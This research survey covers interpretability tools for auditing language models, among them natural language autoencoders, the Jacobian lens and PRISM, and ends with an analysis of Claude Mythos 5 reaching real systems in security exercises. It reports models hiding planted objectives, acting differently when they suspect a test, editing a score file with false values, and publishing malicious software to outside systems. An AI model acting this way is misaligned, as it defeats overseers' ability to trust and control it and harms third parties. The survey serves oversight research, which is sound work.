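That reply assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find, which is not always true. *Pando* (2026) planted rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and trained some models to give no reason for their decisions and others to give a false one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models that gave no reason, using the same rules but a gentler method. This largely avoided the damage that the original training had done to the models' ability to hold a conversation. The logit lens, a simple interpretability tool, converts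 an activation from a middle layer directly into likely next words. It tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model's general abilities had improved more. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

So crude training can make a behaviour harder to find as well as easier, and a tool that fails on a damaged model might work on a healthy one. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a test model still knows as much and converses as well as the original, and that its written reasoning and activations don't give the planted behaviour away. They also suggest repairing some of the damage by averaging the weights of the two models:

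W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original model's weights and W₁ for those of the model with the planted behaviour. The behaviour is at full strength when q is 1 and absent when q is 0. Researchers can choose a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the original model's abilities.

Even a carefully repaired model has an objective that somebody chose. When developers discover a fault that arose in ordinary training, such as the notes that one of Anthropic's models addressed to a nonexistent reviewer, they could create a more realistic test by saving a copy of the model. Auditors who knew nothing about the fault could then look for it, with or without the training data, and the developers could check their answer.

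## Turning Claude's activations into readable text

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call it a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. They used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to find out why the model had handled some requests strangely. The descriptions helped, but many of their details were false, and researchers disagree about how much can be learned from the rest.

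### Earlier ways to put an activation into words

The logit lens finds likely next words by treating an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. It needs no training, but it produces only single words, and those from early layers usually make little sense.

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, copies an activation into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe it. The model can then answer in phrases, but it has not been trained to read activations, and models that have been trained to do so perform much better.

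Choi and colleagues' decoder, which answered questions about a chatbot's user, is one such trained reader. Researchers can train such a reader only on questions whose answers they already know. An NLA avoids this restriction because it is trained to reconstruct the activation itself.

### A round trip through English

An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of at most about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training repeats four steps:

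1. Record an activation, h, while the original model reads some text.
2. Have the verbaliser write a description, z.
3. Have the reconstructor produce its estimate of the activation, AR(z).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to make the estimate more accurate, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

Both models therefore train to reduce the same average error, the squared distance between the original activation and the estimate:

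L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The description affects L only through the reconstructor's estimate of the activation. So a false or unreadable description gets the full reward if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

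The researchers dealt with this by first training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and suggested what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries. These measures keep the English readable, but they don't check whether the descriptions are true. Because of the initial training, the verbaliser also starts out imitating Claude's guesses about what a model thinks.

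### Results on three Claude models

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training. The researchers then ran five tests. In each, they knew something that an activation should contain and checked whether another model could work it out from the description. Scores improved during training for all three NLAs, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, although differences between the Claude models make the comparison hard to interpret.

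A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on these tests too, so they don't show that an NLA reveals anything extra. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found better evidence that NLAs do, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked it when a book passage was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not report when asked directly.

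### An English speaker taken for a Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had given any plausible hint of it. The user later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

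The researchers counted references to languages in the descriptions of five such conversations. The language of the eventual reply came up well before the model started writing in it, while other foreign languages hardly came up. The model seemed to consistently represent the user as someone whose first language was not English.

This made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They searched the data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A model trained on these could learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it.

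The discovery is convincing evidence of where the habit came from, because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right. It is less clear whether the model had formed a belief about the user. It may just have learned to answer certain English messages in Russian, in which case "Russian" in the descriptions could refer to the reply it was about to write.

### A request for an odd number

In a small experiment on Opus 4.6, a user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd one.

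The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded and that this might be a test of alignment. To check whether the information about the reward affected the answer, the researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations and subtracted one from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

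Steering the model by adding this difference at the same token made it give odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the descriptions capture what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker interpretation, in which the edit works like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the activation influences the answer, but not that it represents a belief. On either interpretation, the model treated the code as relevant to what it should answer. But this behaviour depended on the size of the reward in the code, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

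### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If the model thought the situation was staged, its restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one.

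To measure how common this was, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing suspicion if another model judged that at least one description referred to a test. The table combines their results with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

| Where the responses came from | Share showing suspicion |
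|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| A safety test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions by Anthropic's staff | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The 4% for staff is two sessions out of 50, both about designing tests.

With 50 chances to find a suspicious description, about 5% of responses would be flagged even if the error rate were only 0.1% per description. But the low figure for ordinary conversations suggests such errors are uncommon, at least in that kind of text.

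Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure of suspicion rose and fell when it should. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. They also steered the model using a direction derived from prompts that said it was being tested. In all six tests they tried, measured suspicion rose when they steered towards this idea and fell when they steered away from it.

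Šekrst and Geld object that the results would look the same if the activations represented only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. This objection is strongest for SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark's format. Activations can represent a familiar type of exercise without representing that the model is being tested.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. The descriptions did not mention a test even next to a passage where the model wrote that it suspected one. So the model may have noticed a test even when the descriptions don't mention it.

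### Finding the hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model that Anthropic had trained to please its graders and hide that it was doing so. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify this objective. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

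In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing connecting it to reward models.

The researchers trained the NLA on general text that did not include the planted documents about these biases, but they built it from a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents. The verbaliser's descriptions may therefore have come partly from that earlier training and partly from the activations. The descriptions are still useful in an audit, which aims to find out what the model has learned, but the result is weaker evidence that they were faithful to the activations.

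An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not connect them with reward models. When the agent could search only the pre-training data, it often found the planted documents there almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

### How often the details are false

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example from a sentence about someone with the stage name Jonn Hart and the real name Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's description of the activation correctly indicated that the sentence was about a person's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong.

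Such inventions are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the original text. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those that named a person, source or other specific thing, and 24% of those about finer details. False claims were usually on the right subject. For example, an NLA description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the text.

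Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions either contradicted the text or had no support in it. The share of false claims is somewhat lower, since a model may be thinking of something that the text doesn't mention. The descriptions were still informative, because another model could use them to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

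Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to themes than to individual claims, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true. Another check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

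One case from the audit shows how easily a striking word can mislead. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model was noticing the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the more innocent explanation that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and gave its own result more weight than the tool's.

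Researchers have measured error rates only for claims about the text, because they can check those. They have no similar way to measure how often an NLA is wrong about what a model suspects or intends.

### Why a false description can work

A description only has to help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from others, which it can do without being accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the details matter by changing one specific claim at a time in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. But reconstruction also worked after paraphrasing and failed when Dingeto hid the main content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

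Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a description is true. Suppose that a verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything it wrote, and that the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. If s stands for the swap, then

AR(s(s(z))) = AR(z)

The score would be exactly the same, but anyone reading the description would learn the opposite of the truth about the reward.

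The proof doesn't show that real NLAs develop such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which would be surprising if the exact wording carried a hidden message. In Dingeto's toy models, however, all five runs of standard training produced some false wording that the reconstructor relied on.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that an NLA can score well even when few of its claims are accurate. Researchers trained two NLAs for the same Qwen model, one in the normal way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, and about 8% of its claims were plausible. The other reached 0.68, with less than 1% of its claims plausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the end of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much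 of the information it needed.

### Telling similar accounts apart

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions could help someone choose between similar explanations. For each of about 95 conversations, a model had to pick out a true account from false ones that differed in only one or two claims. The score was

gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy with a description from the wrong conversation. Reading the right descriptions gave a gain of 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, while reading the conversation gave 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from.

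The conversation already contained the answer in that test, so nobody would need an NLA to find it. A more relevant test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Linear probes could find this information in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

This is a serious limitation for studying how a model interprets a request. A coding agent asked to clean up a test folder could read the request as "delete everything" or "delete only temporary files", which share a subject but differ in one detail. An NLA might reveal that the agent is thinking about deleting test files without showing which ones it thinks it may delete.

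Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some later fell even as the reconstruction kept improving. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Using these rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague. In both cases, the rewards covered only claims that a judge could check against the text or its likely continuations, not claims about the model's thinking.

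Lek and colleagues instead changed how the NLA measures reconstruction. Their version rewards a description for narrowing the range of activations it could refer to, rather than rewarding only a single best estimate. The change kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

### Words the model has in mind

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reads activations without having another model write about them. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which improves on the logit lens by allowing for what later layers do to an activation. The researchers measured how small changes at one layer affect the last layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, J, which they use to score every word for an activation h:

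scores = W · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next word. The logit lens uses the same formula without J. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model write at some point, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), only a few dozen concepts are active in this form at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. But the model relies on them for multi-step reasoning. When it was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

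Anthropic's researchers compare these patterns to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

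The lens provided stronger evidence of unspoken suspicion than the NLA had. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail under normal conditions, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and related words. Its suspicion therefore seems to be part of why it behaved well, although suppressing several concepts at once could have affected its reasoning in other ways.

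Single words can also be hard to interpret. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The researchers think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers believable, but a list of words can't confirm this.

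Some of what a model knows affects its behaviour without passing through the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If cleaning up folders were as routine for a coding agent as continuing a Spanish passage is for Claude, the agent's interpretation of the request might determine which files it deleted without appearing in the lens.

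## PRISM: recovering the list of instructions a model is holding

A natural language autoencoder describes whatever an activation contains, and the model's instructions may be only a small part of that. PRISM, a tool from June 2026, is designed to list only the instructions. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) calls this task instruction set retrieval. On short prompts, the tool recovers about three quarters of the instructions from the model's activations while the model answers. But an instruction can be on the list even if the model did not follow it.

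### Asking questions about activations

PRISM builds on two earlier methods that answer questions about activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to do this, much as other researchers had trained models to answer questions about images. Their training examples came from conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a personality or a constraint. The model being trained received activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learned to give the right answer, such as "Formal and professional". According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model wrote both the prompts and the questions.

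*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training to about a million examples. It kept the questions from LatentQA and added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third task, the model predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it was given.

An activation oracle is an adapted copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the question and a "?" for each activation. After its second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that "?":

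h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the sizes of the two activations. If h has size 10 and v has size 200, the formula shrinks v to size 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers therefore enter the oracle at a suitable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had not been trained on activations from such models. The researchers warn that it often guesses wrongly and did not learn to express uncertainty.

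### Reading the model or rebuilding the text

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything about the model's thinking. Its training included a lot of practice at predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed a test in which text inversion would not help. They gave a Qwen model pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a necessary fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its area. They inserted the same neutral phrase into the model's reasoning on both problems, gave the oracle the activations at that phrase, and asked it whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict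 on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

In another of their tests, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. Some of the more specific answers were bizarre. When the model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that some of the tests used to support such readers don't require activations. They gave an ordinary language model the original text and a question about it, such as which currency a country uses. Across six kinds of question, a Llama model answered 64% correctly, the same share as a reader trained on LatentQA's data. A Ministral model answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for its trained reader.

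Better training questions help somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that LatentQA's questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that are hard to recover from activations, which may teach the oracle to guess. They trained the oracle on questions about what the model would go on to write in its reasoning. Together with several other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

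The improved oracle still often makes things up. One remedy is to ask it the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

### Why these readers leave instructions out

Gressel and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a polite email to their boss that mentions the date of a meeting but doesn't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. If someone asked an activation oracle what the model was trying to do, "write a polite email to the user's boss" would be a reasonable answer, but it would omit the most important instruction, which is to keep the party secret.

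Earlier readers learned to answer questions or give a general description, and a good description can merge several instructions or leave out minor ones. Their training also rewards them for matching a reference answer token by token, so a correct list in a different order can score lower, while omitting a short prohibition may lower the score only slightly.

### How PRISM produces a list

The main version of PRISM reads Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. After Qwen answers a prompt, PRISM receives Qwen's activations at layer 16, about halfway through the network, for the last 128 tokens of the response. It doesn't receive the prompt, the activations for the prompt's tokens or a question. Any information it gets about the instructions must therefore come from the response activations.

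PRISM consists of Qwen's own weights with a small set of additional ones, which the researchers trained in two stages:

1. They had Qwen3.5-9B read about 280,000 prompts and list the explicit instructions in each. PRISM learned to reproduce these lists from the activations.
2. PRISM wrote six different lists for the same activations, and a judge, another language model, compared each one with the reference list. Reinforcement learning made the lists that scored above the group's average more likely.

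The score in the second stage depends on two quantities:

coverage = reference instructions recovered / reference instructions

hallucination = unsupported items / items listed

The researchers combine them into a reward:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

The length penalty is 0.15 for each item above 1.5 times the number of reference instructions or below half that number. Without this penalty, PRISM could pad the list with paraphrases or merge everything into one vague item.

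Suppose that the email prompt contains five instructions and PRISM lists six items. Four of the instructions are on the list, one item has no basis in the conversation, and the remaining item repeats something in different words. Coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, and hallucination is 1/6. Six items is within the permitted range of 2.5 to 7.5, so there is no length penalty:

0.8 − 0.4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.73

Gressel and colleagues give coverage more weight because an auditor can see and check an unsupported item but can't notice a missing one. However, the formula treats all instructions as equally important, so PRISM would score 0.73 whether it had missed the date of the meeting or the instruction to keep the party secret.

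### PRISM against a reader of the response

The researchers tested PRISM on 1,000 new prompts in four equal groups. The first group contained ordinary requests, and the second contained requests with constraints on role, style or format. In the third, a document or tool output contained an instruction that an attacker had injected to divert the model from its task. In the fourth, the system prompt gave the assistant a covert goal, such as promoting a product while appearing neutral. PRISM's training included no injected instructions or covert goals.

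The researchers compared PRISM with versions of LatentQA and Activation Oracles that they had retrained on Qwen3.5-9B. They also gave Qwen's responses to GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, and asked it to infer the instructions without seeing the prompts or activations.

| Reader | Average coverage | Average hallucination | Coverage of covert goals | Coverage of injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
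| PRISM | 0.767 | 0.020 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 0.691 | 0.037 | 0.824 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5.5, response only | 0.590 | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.536 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.536 | 0.006 | 0.436 | 0.460 |
| LatentQA | 0.442 | 0.021 | 0.368 | 0.344 |

GPT-5.5 recovered more instructions than either of the older activation readers, on average and in each of the four groups. Giving the response to a strong language model would therefore have worked better than using either reader. This doesn't show that activations contain less information than text, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable than a reader built from a 9-billion-parameter model.

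GPT-5.5's reward was only 0.361, mainly because its lists were too long. If a prompt has five instructions, a list of nine items loses 0.225 even if every item is correct. Coverage is therefore the fairer comparison, and PRISM leads by 0.177 on that measure. The lead is larger for covert goals, which a model would try to keep out of its response.

The researchers ran two controls to test how much PRISM relies on information from the prompt. Coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538 when they blocked the prompt, and to 0.443 when they removed it. This is good evidence that PRISM uses information Qwen carries over from the prompt. Without the prompt, PRISM still recovered more than two fifths of the instructions, presumably by working them out from the response, and its list doesn't mark which ones it recovered this way.

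The controls are less informative about the size of each contribution. A model processing a response without the request that led to it is in an unusual state, and PRISM may do worse simply because it never trained on such activations. The controls also can't show that Qwen used the information when it wrote its response.

The correct answers on this task come from the text of the prompt, so PRISM could earn a perfect score by reconstructing the prompt and listing the instructions in it. Such text inversion would therefore not count as cheating.

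### Instructions the model did not follow

PRISM's main limitation, which Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reference lists record only what the prompt told Qwen to do, not which instructions Qwen followed or which ones shaped its response. As with Kwon's probes for praise and criticism, information can be present in a model without determining what the model does.

The clearest evidence comes from prompts that Qwen refused. It carried out none of 1,500 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and only 9 of 300 prompts from DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour. PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions in WildJailbreak and 87.1% in DeceptionBench. When Qwen refused a developer's detailed brief, PRISM reconstructed the brief's seven clauses, while the older readers described the refusal. PRISM's answer was better by the rules of the test, but the older readers'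 answers were closer to what Qwen was doing.

If an auditor finds "promote this product" on PRISM's list, the model had probably received such an instruction, but the auditor has to read the response to find out whether the model obeyed it.

Activations may also contain information about which instructions the model is acting on. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that probes could distinguish a model carrying out its original task from one carrying out an injected instruction, and that the signal generalised across models and attack wordings. Researchers could try to add this information to PRISM's training by rerunning Qwen with one instruction removed at a time and labelling the instructions whose removal changed the response.

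Even a list of the instructions a model followed might not show how it interpreted them. If a programmer asks an agent to clean up the test folder, the reference list will contain "clean up the test folder". PRISM could copy this and get a perfect score without showing whether the agent meant to delete everything or only the temporary files.

The scoring rules are also lenient about this kind of difference. The judge treats an item as supported if the conversation contains the same type of constraint, even if PRISM gets the number, name or scope wrong. If the programmer had written "delete only temporary files" and PRISM listed "delete all files", the mistake would reduce PRISM's coverage but might not count as a hallucination. The hallucination rate of 0.020 therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the items are accurate.

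PRISM sometimes lists instructions that the prompt does not state, such as "be polite". These could reveal more than the stated ones, because an item such as "keep files that a person wrote" would show part of the agent's interpretation. But the judge also accepts items that only the response supports, and Gressel and colleagues concede that some of these may be plausible explanations inferred from that response.

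If an instruction is missing from PRISM's list, that is only weak evidence that the model has lost track of it. Had the list lacked the Slack rule just before OpenAI's agent uploaded its results, the agent might have lost track of the rule, or PRISM might have failed to detect it. PRISM missed almost a quarter of the instructions in much simpler conversations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation represents a concept from whether an oracle can put that concept into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

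### Another judge, other models and longer prompts

Gemma-4-31B scored the main results and had also supplied the rewards during training, so PRISM might have learned to write lists that Gemma in particular scores highly. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 score the same lists. By its scoring, PRISM had a coverage of 0.735 and a hallucination rate of 0.051, compared with 0.503 and 0.028 for Activation Oracles. GPT-5.5 was stricter about unsupported items, but PRISM kept most of its lead.

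Both judges agreed fairly well with people who had scored a sample by hand. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.817 for Gemma and 0.813 for GPT-5.5 on coverage, and 0.705 and 0.760 on hallucination. The reference lists also seem to record the prompts reliably, since a manual check found 176 of 180 items correct.

The method works on other small models, though not equally well. Average coverage was 0.709 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.617 on Ministral-3-8B, both well above the older readers' coverage. On 24,953 examples from three public collections of prompt injections, the Qwen version had a coverage of 0.772. Nobody has shown that the method would work as well on the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

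Most of the main test prompts contained five to seven instructions and were no longer than about 1,000 tokens, whereas a coding agent may work through hundreds of files and command outputs after it reads a rule. PRISM processes only 128 tokens at a time, and its coverage fell to 0.528 when the researchers gave it just 16. Coverage declined only slightly, to 0.726, on the longest responses tested (1,025 to 2,048 tokens), but an agent's run can be far longer.

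The covert goals in the test were also written in the prompt, so an operator could have found them by reading it, as Qwen did to produce the reference lists. PRISM would be more useful for finding an objective that a model acquired in training, such as pleasing its graders, because no prompt would contain it. Gressel and colleagues did not test PRISM on such a model.

### What stored activations can give away

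Because PRISM can recover instructions without the prompt, someone with access to stored activations could use it to extract a company's confidential system prompt or a user's private request. In the email example, the list would reveal the surprise party even if the response never mentioned it.

Gressel and colleagues recommend that companies treat activations as sensitive data, restrict who can see them, keep them no longer than necessary and tell users about the monitoring. Deleting activations makes it harder to investigate incidents later, since investigators may need those from a run that nobody thought suspicious at the time. The researchers also advise against using PRISM as the only basis for punishing someone or making another high-stakes decision, because a false item in its output could make a model appear to have followed a hidden goal.

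## Did Claude Mythos 5 believe its targets were simulated?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and then entered a real company's database. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), the models at first believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation.

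The company withdrew this claim on September 9. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the researchers write that they should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then they had questioned the models partway through the runs, repeated the runs with altered evidence, and examined the models' activations.

The answer affects what needs fixing. If Mythos 5 mistook the internet for a replica, the main fix is to isolate the exercise properly and describe it accurately. If it suspected that its targets were real and continued anyway, better isolation would contain the model but wouldn't change how it treats people who get in the way of its task.

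### A false statement in the prompt

In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

Someone who reads that there is no internet access and then finds a working connection could interpret the statement in two ways. It could be an accurate description of the exercise, in which case anything they reach through the connection must be simulated. Or it could be a mistake that still shows the organisers didn't want anyone to use the internet, and only this interpretation gives the reader a reason to stop.

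In August, Anthropic advised outside testers to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, and to list what is in scope. This would have removed most of the ambiguity, although a model could still decide that it had found a replica and that the instruction didn't cover replicas.

Anthropic initially called the models' mistake arguably reasonable, because security exercises often include realistic details. On that view, such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

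### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. Early in the run, it wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that carrying out its plan on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but decided that it was probably in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections, although they were genuine, and it thought the date, 2026, showed that the environment was staged. Later, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted actors.

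Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, or about 1%. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the rest.

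The model could therefore recognise the signs, but the comparison probably exaggerates its bias. The copies had to answer the question, which the original model could ignore. They also had not read the prompt saying that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted that prompt would have had some reason to discount a single odd sign.

It is harder to justify discounting one sign after another for more than a thousand actions. Suppose that the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After n independent signs,

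odds that the internet is real = 2ⁿ / 99

After one sign that the internet is real, the odds are still about 50 to 1 in favour of a simulation, but after ten they are about 10 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The signs would leave the odds unchanged only if Mythos 5 assumed the simulation was good enough to reproduce them all, and it never tested that assumption systematically.

### Interrupting the run with questions

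The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answer.

| Point in the run of 1,881 actions | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to its plan (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| By action 250 | About 15% |
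| From action 870 until after it published the software | Near zero |
| After action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that Mythos 5 knowingly chose a plan that might do harm. The evidence kept coming from the real internet, so it doesn't explain the later decline. The model may have relied more and more on its own earlier statements. The last two changes in the table each came just after a compaction, in which software condenses a long transcript to make room for more. The first compaction may have kept the model's conclusion but not its doubts, and the second may have dropped some of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

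The answers also depended on the stated audience. When the model was told its answer was a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

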